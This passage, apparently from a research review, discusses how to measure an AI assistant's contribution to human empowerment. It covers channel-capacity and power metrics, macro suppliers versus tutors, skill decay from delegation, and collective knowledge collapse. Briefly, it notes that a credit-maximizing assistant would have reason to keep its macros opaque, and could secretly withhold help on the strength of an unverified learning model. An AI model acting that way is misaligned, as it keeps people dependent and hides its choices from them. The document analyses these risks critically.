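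People don't simply build on whatever comes first, though. In another version of the experiment, the second set kept the number of stripes at one, so two rules fitted all six examples: multiply and then subtract, or subtract and then multiply. About a quarter of participants gave the multiply-first rule, and only one person gave the other. If people were just building on what they had stored, reversing the sets should have reversed this preference. When they were reversed, fewer people found the multiply-first rule (8.7%), but only five gave the other one. The researchers suggest that people also have a default preference for combining parts by addition. Even in the most helpful order, most people didn't find the rule. The sessions also lasted only about ten minutes, so the experiments don't show how long a stored concept survives.

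Practice also helps more when the problems have something in common. In *Bootstrapping in Geometric Puzzle Solving*, He, Zhao and Bramley trained one group on shape puzzles whose best solutions shared a sequence of actions, and another on puzzles of similar difficulty without a shared sequence. The first group did better.

### Choosing where to divide a task

People also have to decide where to divide a task. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone walking from work to a post office they rarely visit. They know how to get to a café on the way, and the route from there is easy, so they plan to reach the café first. The café is a subgoal, an intermediate point that splits one planning problem into two smaller ones.

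The theory has three levels. At the lowest level, the person plans the individual moves to a subgoal. Above that, they choose a sequence of subgoals for a particular trip. At the top, they choose which places to keep as possible subgoals for all their trips. A set of subgoals is good if it keeps the sum of travel and planning low on average. If each step and each unit of planning count equally, a detour of two steps that saves ten units of planning lowers the total by eight. A friend's house across town makes a poor subgoal because it only helps on trips to see that friend.

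The best subgoals also depend on how the person plans. In the simulations, a subgoal halfway along a route reduces the work of a systematic search but increases that of a search that wanders at random.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, tested the theory on 806 people. Each person learned a map of eight connected places by making trips across it, seeing only the connections from their current position. The researchers then named a start and a destination and asked which place the person would visit along the way. Among theories that derive the best subgoals from some purpose, the one based on planning effort predicted the answers best. A simpler rule, picking the place that lies on the largest share of shortest routes, did better still. Its predictions are close to the theory's, so people may use something like it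 as a shortcut, although working it out exactly would also take a lot of effort.

In these answers, people said what they would do, which only loosely matched what they actually did. When several shortest routes were available, people had taken one through their reported subgoal 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The instructions had also suggested that setting subgoals might help.

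For the analyst, a table of cleaned sales by region is like the café. Many different reports are built from it, so it is a sensible place to stop, check the figures and save the work.

### What a person who only receives macros may miss

None of these studies tested an assistant, so applying them to the analyst with the supplier is an inference. It seems likely that someone who only receives finished macros could miss three things.

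People who receive a finished abstraction may not get its intermediate parts. An analyst who built "compare years" also has "regional totals" and can use it for a request about a single year, while an analyst who received "compare years" as one piece has nothing smaller to work with. The closest evidence comes from the computer model that saved only finished solutions. It completed the chain experiment but failed from the ninth target onward in the shared-part experiment, which required parts it had never saved. A supplier could avoid this problem by handing over the parts separately, and an analyst who opened the macro might find them there.

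They may also not know where the macro fails. Someone who wrote "compare years" is more likely to remember that it assumes twelve months. The experiments don't test this, because a saved picture in the Pattern Builder Task can't fail. Building something yourself also doesn't guarantee that you understand it, as shown by the people who held on to their complicated rules about eggs and sticks.

Finally, they may get less practice at guessing what will recur. Each time a person saves a helper, they are guessing that future tasks will need it, and they find out from those tasks whether they were right. With the supplier, the analyst makes no such guesses. In the chain experiment, 17 of 30 participants saved new helpers during a final period of free play, when they had no targets to match. Those who had saved more helpers earlier were more likely to do so. Practice could explain this, but so could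 a greater liking for helpers.

An assistant that has seen thousands of analysts' requests may be better than any one analyst at guessing what will come up again. The analyst's guesses matter most when the assistant is unavailable, or when the analyst has heard about something that isn't in past requests, such as next year's move to thirteen periods.

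## Crediting an assistant when capacity is treated as fixed

The simplest way to credit an assistant is to use a static capacity model and compare what a person can do with and without the assistant. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a person's empowerment with the assistant under study from their empowerment with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. A positive result means the assistant has taken power away, for example by reserving every meeting room for one manager so that nobody else can book one. Reversing the sign gives the assistant's credit relative to the reference assistant.

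### Empowerment as a channel

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 with an idea from communications engineering. The capacity of a channel, such as a noisy telephone line, is the most information that a sender can get through it. Salge and colleagues apply this to a person by treating their actions as the message sent and what they later perceive as the message received:

E = max I(A; S)

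A is an action or a sequence of actions, S is the outcome the person perceives, and I is the mutual information between the two. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the available actions, so E depends on what the person could do rather than what they usually do.

If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment (E) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes. In an example maze from Salge and colleagues, a person can step in four directions or stand still. Five moves allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, but many end on the same square, and each square counts only once. The sequences lead to at most 61 squares, so empowerment is at most 5.9 bits.

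When actions are unreliable, capacity depends on how they fail. Suppose the analyst has eight report procedures that each work half the time. If a failure is an obvious crash, the capacity is half of three bits, or 1.5 bits. If a failure silently produces one of the other seven reports at random, the capacity drops to about 0.6 bits, because the report that comes out is weak evidence of which one the analyst chose.

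### Empowerment as an assistant's objective

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, made this number part of an assistant's objective by adding the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward:

R = R₀ + c · E

R₀ covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight on the person's empowerment. Du and colleagues wanted a robot that would move the obstacles in a blocked hallway so the person could walk, rather than one that would carry the person down it.

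A simulation tested the idea on a person trapped by four heavy blocks in the middle of a grid. With the empowerment assistant, the person reached their goal in all 100 trials, in an average of 4.8 steps. An assistant that inferred the goal from the person's movements also succeeded every time when it had only two goals to consider and one of them was right, and the person needed only 2.6 steps. But when it had to treat every square as a possible goal, its success rate fell to 50%. It failed when it pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further clues.

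Empowerment takes a long time to compute, so in tests with real people Du and colleagues substituted the variance of the final positions across simulated random runs. An assistant using this measure helped people land a spacecraft in the video game Lunar Lander more often, mainly by keeping the craft stable.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces the maximum with what the person actually does. Its "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between the person's current action and later states, given how the person and the assistant currently behave, summed over time with less weight on the distant future. An assistant can estimate it by watching the person.

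Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the older quantity "potential empowerment" and illustrate the difference with a mountain. Someone maximizing potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where every trail is open, and stays there, while someone maximizing effective empowerment goes down the different trails. An analyst who could produce 64 different reports but only ever produces 16 of them, equally often, has six bits of potential empowerment and four of effective empowerment. An analyst who needs the same report every morning has no effective empowerment, even if that report serves them well.

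Neither quantity is defined in terms of the person's goals, but raising effective empowerment can still help the person reach them. Myers and colleagues prove that the person's average reward is at least (e/β)√E, where E is now effective empowerment and e is about 2.718. They assume that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that every state is reachable, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states. They also treat β as a constant.

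Ji and colleagues prove a related result for potential empowerment. If there is a finite list of states and the possible tasks favor no particular direction, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a task that the person learns about later. They also show that the guarantee can fail completely if some kinds of task are more likely than others, or if states vary continuously. The first exception matters for the analyst, whose requests often repeat the same few combinations. Macros are useful because of this repetition, so the guarantee doesn't apply in the cases where macros help.

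### Empower: writing what is easy to predict

Empower, a method from Ellis and colleagues, turns effective empowerment into a rule for choosing training examples. It picks a random point in an existing program and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the following text is. The training example is the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where the designer chooses the threshold η.

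Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.3. The first three have a combined probability of 0.91, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.27. If η is 0.32, the cutoff is 0.80, so the example ends after the third word. The assistant learns to write those three words and leave the fourth to the person.

Uncertainty is linked to empowerment by an inequality, since the mutual information between a person's next word and the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about that word. If the word is nearly certain, writing it gives the person almost no influence over the program, so they lose little by letting the assistant write it. But a word can be hard to predict without mattering much. The assistant may stop at both an unusual variable name and the choice of an algorithm, although only the algorithm affects what the program does.

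Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with a language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer solved 17.6% of 554 problems with a small assistant trained with Empower, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. The programs used to train the assistant also came from a language model. The simulated programmer was as skilled on the last problem as on the first, so the test treats its capacity as fixed by design.

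They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person got a Python problem, either tracking a player who walks around a grid with lava squares or simulating a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant had Empower training, with a looser threshold than in the simulation. The other was the same language model without that training, limited to short suggestions.

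| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 people, 14 preferred Empower, which is statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the difference in relevance is not (p = 0.24). People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but saw fewer of them, so they accepted fewer in total, roughly 17 compared with 21 from the other assistant. Empower's advantage seems to be that it interrupts less and makes fewer mistakes.

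The study didn't measure later unassisted skill, because participants worked alone only at the beginning. The results show which assistant people liked working with, but not whether either one changed what they could do without it.

The effects probably also differ between beginners and experts. Ellis and colleagues describe their assistant as doing the "easy tasks" so that the person can do the interesting work, and their method measures ease by what a language model can predict. An expert would find joining two tables tedious, but a new analyst may never have done it. The text is equally predictable in both cases, so the assistant writes it for both, and the new analyst loses a chance to practice.

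### Counting the goals a person can attain

For each goal a person might have, Heitzig and Potham define the person's capability C as the discounted probability of attaining it. C is 1 once the person has attained the goal. Before that,

C(now) = γ × the expected value of C at the next step

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the value of goals that take longer. If the analyst has an 80% chance of finishing a report in exactly three steps, and no chance otherwise, then with γ = 0.9 the capability is 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 0.58.

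The expected value depends on a model of how someone with that goal would behave, including their habits and mistakes. This is the main departure from channel capacity. The person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where Σ sums over all the possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that favors reliable options. For example, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. Suppose someone else can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, so that they can attain any of four goals with a probability of one half. If ζ were 1, this person would also have one bit. With ζ = 2 they have none, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

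Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 for reasons of symmetry. A person who can choose any of k outcomes with certainty has a power of log₂ k. If the outcome is random and the person cannot influence it, ζ = 2 gives the opposite value, −log₂ k.

With the analyst's eight unreliable procedures, ζ = 2 and no discounting, the power is log₂(8 × 1/4), or one bit. Whether a failure is a crash or a wrong report matters only if there is time for another attempt. An obvious crash is then better, because the analyst knows to try again.

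*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version of the theory and includes a small simulation. In all five training runs, a robot that didn't know a simulated person's goal learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way.

### The best length for a menu

Because this measure includes mistakes, a longer menu can leave a person with less power. Suppose an assistant offers k options, each leading to a different goal, and the person wants one of those goals. The right option has a utility of 1 and the others have a utility of 0. If the person's default policy is even, the formula for bounded choice gives the probability of picking the right option as

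p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

The same probability applies to all k goals, so apart from a constant for discounting, the person's power is

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ p

Adding options raises the first term and lowers the second. The best length is where the two effects balance, which happens when 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1). Solving for k gives

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options for someone with β = 3 and about 6 for someone with β = 2.

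| Options | Channel capacity (bits) | Power at β = 3 (bits) | Power at β = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 19 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 64 | 6.0 | 1.9 | −0.5 |

An assistant that maximized channel capacity would keep adding options forever, whereas Heitzig and Potham's assistant would stop, and sooner for a person who makes more mistakes.

But it would stop later than many people might like. With 19 options and β = 3, the person picks the right one only 53% of the time, because with ζ = 2 the best menu is always one where the person chooses wrongly about half the time. With ζ = 3, the best menu at β = 3 has nine or ten options, and the person is right about 70% of the time. If a wrong report has serious consequences, the analyst would probably want a higher ζ than the symmetry argument gives.

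The result also depends on the even default policy, and someone with good habits could cope with a longer menu.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how an assistant gets credit under these measures for supplying macros. A person has four operations and plans two choices ahead. Each sequence of two choices leads to a different outcome, so the person can reach 4 × 4 = 16 outcomes, or four bits of empowerment.

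The assistant then supplies four macros. The person can now choose from eight items and still plans two choices ahead. If every pair again reaches a different outcome, there are 8 × 8 = 64 outcomes, or six bits. A static model therefore credits the assistant with two bits in every period when the macros are available.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) uses much the same device, but its purpose is to make empowerment easier to calculate. Its method, "impoverished empowerment", keeps only the action sequences that contribute most and treats each one as a single action, or macro, for building longer sequences.

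The credit in the example depends on no two pairs of choices leading to the same place. Real macros often overlap. For example, if one macro does steps A and B and another does B and C, then the first macro followed by C gives the same result as A followed by the second. If overlaps left only 32 different outcomes, the credit would be one bit. The credit also depends on how far ahead the person plans. With the same four macros, someone who planned three choices ahead would go from 64 outcomes to 512, and the credit would be three bits.

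The credit also shrinks if the person makes mistakes. Suppose that at each of the two choices, the right item has a utility of 1 and the others 0, and that one mistake ruins the plan. The table applies Heitzig and Potham's measure with ζ = 2 and no discounting. In its last row, the person picks a whole plan from one long list.

| Measure | Four operations | With four macros | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
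| Channel capacity | 4 bits | 6 bits | 2 bits |
| Power at β = 3, two separate choices | 3.2 bits | 4.3 bits | 1.1 bits |
| Power at β = 2, two separate choices | 2.03 bits | 2.15 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Power at β = 3, one list of plans | 2.4 bits | 1.9 bits | −0.5 bits |

The same macros can be worth two bits, almost nothing, or less than nothing, depending on how the person chooses. They are worth the most when the person can pick them one at a time from a short menu.

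None of these figures depends on what the person learns. Suppose two people use the macros for ten periods. One studies how the macros are built and could write all four by the end. The other only types their names. The assistant's credit, measured by channel capacity, is two bits per period in both cases, or 20 bits in total.

### When a static model is good enough

A static model is reasonable for short periods. If the analyst is covering for a colleague for two weeks, their skill will hardly change, and what matters is how many reports they can deliver in that time.

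Treating capacity as fixed is also reasonable when the tool is dependable. People can benefit from a corkscrew without being able to make one. Likewise, if the assistant is available whenever the analyst needs a comparison, the 48 extra outcomes in the worked example count as much as the original 16.

The strongest argument for a static model is that it doesn't require anyone to predict how people learn. Du and colleagues found that an assistant with a wrong list of goals could do worse than one with no list, and a wrong theory of learning could do similar damage. An assistant that expected the person to discover the four macros alone might withhold them. If the person never discovered them, they would lose the full 20 bits over ten periods and learn nothing. Static measures also need less data. Ellis and colleagues trained their assistant entirely on existing text, with no record of anyone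 improving.

One reply is that treating capacity as fixed also amounts to predicting that people won't learn. That is probably close to true for an experienced analyst over two weeks, but for someone in the first year of their first job, even a crude estimate of how fast people learn would probably be more accurate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, which holds people's behavior fixed to isolate the assistant's effect even though real people may adapt.

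### Where a static model misleads

The errors are largest when the assistant mainly changes what the person can do. Suppose a tutor spends one period teaching the person to build the four macros, after which the person can reach all 64 outcomes alone. A static model would leave out this gain, just as it left out the tutor's eight reports.

Measuring the person's skill again each period doesn't solve this. After the lesson, the person can reach 64 outcomes with or without the tutor, so the subtraction gives the tutor zero credit. The supplier keeps getting two bits of credit per period as long as the person can't manage alone. If the person learned to write the supplier's macros, the supplier's credit would also fall to zero. An assistant trained to maximize this credit would therefore have a reason to keep its macros hard to understand.

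Asking people which assistant they prefer doesn't solve the problem either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that training an assistant for short-term satisfaction may encourage behavior that undermines long-term empowerment. Ellis and colleagues didn't train their assistant on people's ratings, but the main result of their human study is a rating people gave within minutes of using the assistant.

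Static models can represent some of the value of understanding a macro. Salge and colleagues distinguish the empowerment of someone who knows what situation they are in from that of someone who doesn't. Suppose an analyst has two macros, and the company's calendar may have either twelve months or thirteen periods. Under one calendar, the first macro produces a sales report and the second a stock report, and under the other they swap. An analyst who knows the calendar can choose either report and has one bit of empowerment, while one who thinks both calendars equally likely and can't check has zero.

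So a static model can give more credit for a macro that comes with an explanation, but it can't represent how the analyst would come to understand an unexplained macro, or how quickly they would forget. Heitzig and Potham let β vary with the state of the world, so a modeler could make the model developmental by including the person's skill in the state and letting it change.

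## Treating capacity as something that grows and decays

The state of the world is everything about the present that affects what can happen next. A static model of the analyst's job might include the tables, the waiting requests and the time of day in that state. A developmental model also includes the abstractions the analyst owns, so the value of a lesson can include the reports it enables the analyst to deliver later.

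A developmental model also needs a rule for how skill changes from one period to the next. A simple one is

K′ = K + aP + bT − dDK

K is the number of the person's own abstractions at the start of a period, and K′ is the number at the start of the next.

The term aP is the gain from practice. P is the share of the work the person does unaided, and a is how many abstractions they would discover in a full period of unaided work. The term bT is the gain from teaching, where T is the share of the period spent on lessons and b is how many abstractions a full period of lessons provides. The last term is the loss from disuse. D is the share of the person's abstractions that they don't use during the period, and d is the fraction of those they forget.

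Suppose an analyst owns five abstractions, works unaided half the time and spends a quarter of the time on lessons. With a = 0.4 and b = 1, practice adds 0.2 and teaching adds 0.25. If two of the five abstractions go unused and d = 0.25, the analyst loses 0.5. The total falls slightly, to 4.95, despite the practice and lessons. The fractional total is an average over many similar analysts.

When a supplier does all the work, P and T are both zero, so K can only stay the same or fall. The rule is crude because it treats every abstraction as equally easy to learn. The egg-and-stick experiments suggest that people discover more when they have already stored the right parts. A modeler could include this by letting the parameter a increase with K.

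### Learning by doing and human capital

Economists have used rules like this since the 1960s. In 1962, Kenneth Arrow proposed that workers become more productive as they gain experience in production. One of his examples was aircraft manufacturing, where the labor needed for each new airframe fell with the cube root of the number already built, so the eighth took about half as much work as the first. This learning corresponds to the practice term, and it requires no separate training because people learn while they produce.

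In Yoram Ben-Porath's 1967 model, people give up earnings when they spend time building skill, and their skill wears out at a steady rate. They invest most when they are young, because they have more years left to use what they learn and they give up less pay while learning it. By the same reasoning, a lesson is worth more to an analyst in the first year of the job than to one who is about to move into management.

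Gary Becker argued in 1962 that competitive firms won't pay for skills their workers could take to another employer. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) applies this to a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. Giving a worker more of the task lowers output now but builds skill for the next period. If workers can't leave, the firm has the most reason to involve the least skilled, who have the most to learn and could step in when the AI fails. If workers can leave, the chance to build skill also attracts them, and the firm may involve the more skilled ones most.

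Singh and colleagues also distinguish an AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). Greater reliability makes a human fallback less necessary. But in their model, workers learn best alongside a system that usually works and occasionally fails, so the firm may involve workers most when reliability is moderate.

### The supplier and the tutor over ten periods

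The worked example from the static model can now include skill. As before, the person starts with four bits of power, and the supplier's four macros raise it to six in every period. The person never learns to build the macros, so their own power stays at four bits.

The tutor teaches the person one own abstraction per period, and the person forgets nothing. After t lessons, the person has 4 + t items to choose from in each of their two choices and can reach (4 + t)² outcomes, so their power is 2 log₂(4 + t) bits. The first lesson takes effect in the second period.

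| Period | Power with the supplier | Power with the tutor | Supplier's running total | Tutor's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.0 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.2 | 18 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.0 | 30 | 25.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 7.4 | 60 | 59.9 |
| 11 | 6 | 7.6 | 66 | 67.5 |

The tutor catches up on power in the fifth period, but its cumulative total doesn't catch up until the eleventh. After ten periods the two totals are almost equal. If someone switched off both assistants at that point, one person would have 4 bits of power and the other 7.6.

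Small changes to the example decide which assistant comes out ahead.

| Change | Supplier, ten periods | Tutor, ten periods | Tutor leads from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 59.9 | Period 11 |
| Assistant missing in period 10 | 58 | 59.9 | Period 10 |
| Assistant missing in period 1 | 58 | 56.5 | Period 12 |
| Each period counts 95% as much as the one before | 48.2 | 46.8 | Period 12 |
| One abstraction every two periods | 60 | 50.9 | Period 21 |
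| Person forgets 20% of their abstractions each period | 60 | 54.5 | Period 29 |

If an outage falls in the tenth period, the supplier does two bits worse but the tutor does no worse, because the person already has nine abstractions and the missed lesson would only have helped later. An outage in the first period hurts the tutor more than the supplier, because the missed lesson leaves the person one abstraction behind from then on. The tutor does better than the supplier over the ten periods only if the outage falls in the fourth period or later. If an outage is equally likely in every period, a chance of about 2% per period is enough for the tutor to do better on average.

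Discounting can reverse the result. If each period counts only 80% as much as the one before, the tutor never catches up, no matter how many periods there are.

Forgetting can also keep the tutor from overtaking the supplier. With one lesson per period, the person's library stops growing when they forget one abstraction for each one they learn. At a forgetting rate of 20% per period, the library levels off at five abstractions, one more than the supplier provides. At 25%, it levels off at four, so the tutor never overtakes the supplier. The calculation assumes that lessons don't refresh old abstractions, but a good tutor would probably choose exercises that reuse them.

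### When reliance depends on performance

In the example, the person's reliance on the assistant never changes. Huang and Vishnoi let reliance and skill affect each other. They measure skill as a number θ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best possible performance, and p is the share of tasks the person delegates. Skill then changes at the rate

θ(1 − θ) [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first part inside the square brackets is learning from tasks the person does alone. It shrinks as θ approaches 1, because a skilled person makes fewer mistakes to learn from. The second part is decay from delegated tasks, and Δ sets its strength. The factor in front of the brackets keeps skill between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose this factor for mathematical convenience and don't present it as a finding about human learning.

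If a person always delegates the same share of tasks, their skill eventually settles at the same level regardless of where it started. With Δ = 2, someone who delegates 10% of tasks ends up at about 82% of the best possible skill, someone who delegates 30% at 54%, and someone who delegates half at 33%.

When people instead delegate more as the AI outperforms them, there are two stable outcomes. Either the person stops delegating and becomes highly skilled, or they delegate everything and their skill falls to its default level. Two people who start with nearly the same skill and habits can end up with opposite outcomes. Beginners are most at risk because even modest delegation can lead them to low skill, but heavy enough reliance can do the same to an expert.

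Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually performs worse with it than they would have without it. The proof makes the generous assumption that a person working alone always improves towards perfect skill, while the AI stays at a fixed level below it, so the person must eventually overtake the AI. An analyst who would level off at 60% alone would never overtake an assistant at 80%, so the argument wouldn't apply to them.

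Even under these assumptions, the crossover can take a long time. By their equation, someone who starts at 40% and works alone takes about fifteen times as long to overtake an AI at 90% as to overtake an AI at 50%. A better AI therefore looks like the right choice for longer and also leads more people to the low-skill outcome.

In another version of the model, people learn by studying the AI's output. This raises the low-skill outcome without removing it. If the AI is at 80% and the learning effect is as strong as the decay, a person who delegates everything ends up at 40%.

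### What Heitzig and Potham's framework already allows

The people in Heitzig and Potham's framework don't know what the assistant intends to do next, but they adapt to what it has already done, because its past conduct has shaped the present state. A modeler could therefore represent an analyst who stopped practicing after a year of being given ready-made macros, though Heitzig and Potham don't propose an update rule for skill.

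Heitzig and Potham give an example of a behavior model in which a person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise chooses with reliability β. They let β depend on the state, which gives the assistant a reason to bring about states in which people choose better.

Making a person more reliable can add much more power than giving them macros. In the worked example, four macros add only 0.12 bits of power for a person with β = 2 who makes two separate choices. If the assistant instead raised that person's β to 3 without supplying macros, their power over the four basic operations would rise by about 1.2 bits. Doing both would add about 2.2 bits, because a more reliable person can make better use of the macros. But a rise in β isn't necessarily a lasting gain in skill. Good lighting or a quiet office might also help the analyst make fewer mistakes, and that benefit would end when the analyst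 left the room.

Heitzig and Potham address dependence separately. The designer adds a chance δ, at each step, that the assistant stops working for a while or for good, and the assistant must plan for that possibility even if it is more reliable than δ implies. They require δ to be greater than 1 − γᵣ, where γᵣ is how much the assistant values power at the next step relative to power now. If γᵣ is 0.99, δ must be above 1%, so the assistant expects to fail within 100 steps on average but still gives the future a lot of weight in its plans. They also suggest adding a chance that the assistant becomes corrupt and starts working against human power.

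An assistant that plans for a 5% chance of failure when the true chance is 0.1% may spend time on lessons that the person would have been better off without.

Another part of the objective works against the tutor. Heitzig and Potham want power to be fairly even over time, so their formula penalizes low power in one period more than it rewards an equally large gain in another. In the ten-period example, with no discounting and both relevant parameters set to 1, the tutor pulls ahead in the fifteenth period instead of the eleventh, because the person's weak first few periods count heavily and later gains only partly make up for them.

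This helps explain why Heitzig and Potham expect the assistant to teach but haven't proved that it would. Whether teaching is the best plan depends on how fast people learn, how fast they forget and how much the assistant values the future, and their axioms don't specify any of the three. With the same objective, the assistant could be a tutor to someone who forgets 10% of their abstractions per period and a supplier to someone who forgets 30%.

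### Objections to modeling how people learn

One objection is that the learning rules have too little evidence behind them. Surveys taken at a single point in time link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, but as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) acknowledges, they don't establish that anyone's skill has declined. People whose skills were already weaker may use AI more.

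In some models, the loss of skill also follows directly from an assumption. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) assumes that assistance and effort are perfect substitutes, so each unit of help replaces a unit of the effort that maintains skill. As a result, more assistance always leads to lower skill in the long run. The result could be different if an assistant's explanations led people to try harder.

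Randomized trials provide better evidence on part of the question. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports several trials in which assistance reduced what people could do alone. Such results support including some effect on skill in a model, but a short trial can't show how much a person forgets over a year. To estimate the rates in their model, Huang and Vishnoi suggest recording which tasks people delegate and regularly giving them test tasks to do alone. Some designers avoid having to estimate such rates by building assistance that needs no explicit model of learning, as in *Proximal State Nudging*.

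Another objection is that errors grow with the length of the forecast, as the ten-period example illustrates. The tutor's total is 54.5 bits at a forgetting rate of 20% and 53.4 bits at 25%. A researcher who watched real people for ten periods would struggle to tell these totals apart, yet the tutor eventually wins at 20% and never does at 25%.

A shorter forecast avoids that error by leaving out the later periods, but this gives them no value, which is also a strong assumption if the analyst will be in the job for years. It is better to forecast a long way ahead and revise the forecast often. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" in an assistant's model of human behavior. They have the assistant favor the plan that looks best without committing to it fully, in case its model is wrong.

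The most serious objection, also raised as an argument for static models, is that an assistant can use a wrong model to justify withholding help. Nobody can check its prediction about learning when it acts on it, and the person may not know that the assistant could have done more.

Over twenty periods in the example, the supplier provides 120 bits, while the tutor provides about 144 if the lessons work and only 80 if the person learns nothing. Teaching therefore provides more bits on average only if the assistant can be at least 63% confident that the lessons will work. Over ten periods, teaching always provides less, because even successful lessons yield slightly fewer than the supplier's 60 bits.

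But the assistant can change its approach during the twenty periods. Suppose it teaches for two periods, tests whether the person has learned anything, and switches to supplying macros if not. Failed lessons now lose only four bits, leaving a total of 116, and teaching is worth trying if the chance of success is at least 14%. This assumes two periods are enough to tell, which may be too optimistic for a skill that takes months to develop. The assistant could also tell the person what it is holding back and let them choose, which would address the secrecy part of the objection.

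### When the skill belongs to a community

The tutor and the supplier each affect one person's library, but people also learn from what others have worked out and shared. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to that shared knowledge when individuals rely on AI.

In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to understand bonds and know how much risk they can tolerate. The same effort to learn produces both, but people make that effort to improve their own decisions, and the general knowledge they add mostly benefits others. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (MIT Stone Center, 2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer benefits from fixing it, while a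 public explanation of the fix mainly helps strangers.

The shared stock of general knowledge follows its own update rule, which in simplified form is

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + Σ²

X measures how precise the community's general knowledge is, E is how much precision people's efforts add during the period, and Σ² is how much the world changes before the next one. If X = 4, E = 1 and Σ² = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, so X′ is 4. The community has to add one unit of precision each period to keep X at 4. If E drops by half, X′ is about 3.7.

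The AI in the basic model gives people advice about their own situation and adds nothing to general knowledge. Because the advice replaces part of what effort would have provided, people put in less effort. This is a sensible choice for each of them and leaves them better off in the short run. But the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks, which makes effort less rewarding for the next generation, who then learn even less.

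Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. When shared knowledge is already scarce, a further fall by a factor of 100 reduces the effort needed to maintain it by a factor of 10,000, but reduces the personal reward for effort by a factor of only 10. If the elasticity is 4, actual effort falls by a factor of 10⁴, or 10,000, the same as the effort needed. If the elasticity is higher, actual effort falls by more than the effort needed, and the remaining knowledge shrinks toward zero.

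Below 4, more accurate AI reduces the shared stock of knowledge without wiping it out. Above 4, there is a tipping point, and a community that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it, while one that starts with enough keeps a good deal. If the AI's accuracy passes a certain threshold, every community loses all its general knowledge, however much it started with. Personal advice is then useless too, because in the model nobody can apply it without general knowledge.

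Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. For communities whose shared knowledge is at risk of collapse, they derive a policy of suspending the AI's advice until that knowledge recovers, then permanently limiting the AI's accuracy. Better sharing of what people learn always helps, but with diminishing returns, since the AI accuracy a very large community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the community's size.

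This model describes how a community develops, but each person in it lives for only one period, so nobody acquires a skill and later forgets it. The model matters for the analyst's question because an assistant could increase each user's power while weakening the source they all learn from. Adding up the credit from individual users would miss that loss.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on, that AI can produce general knowledge, and that people have raised similar alarms about many earlier technologies. It also considers the proposed policy politically infeasible.

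The point about general knowledge is right for mathematics, where computers can check proofs and AI systems already produce new results. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some general knowledge of its own. The stock of general knowledge then no longer falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it by discouraging effort. If the AI is productive enough, the community could end up knowing more than before. Acemoglu and colleagues have less of an answer on the elasticity, since they describe their analysis as purely theoretical.

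Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to modeling people as living for only one period. Real generations overlap, and older people pass on what they know. Robbins argues that including this would change the conclusions about when knowledge collapses. In an office, a senior analyst who learned to build reports by hand can still explain them to a junior colleague who has only used the supplier. That protection lasts as long as some senior analysts have the skill, and the junior analysts who will replace them may not have learned it.

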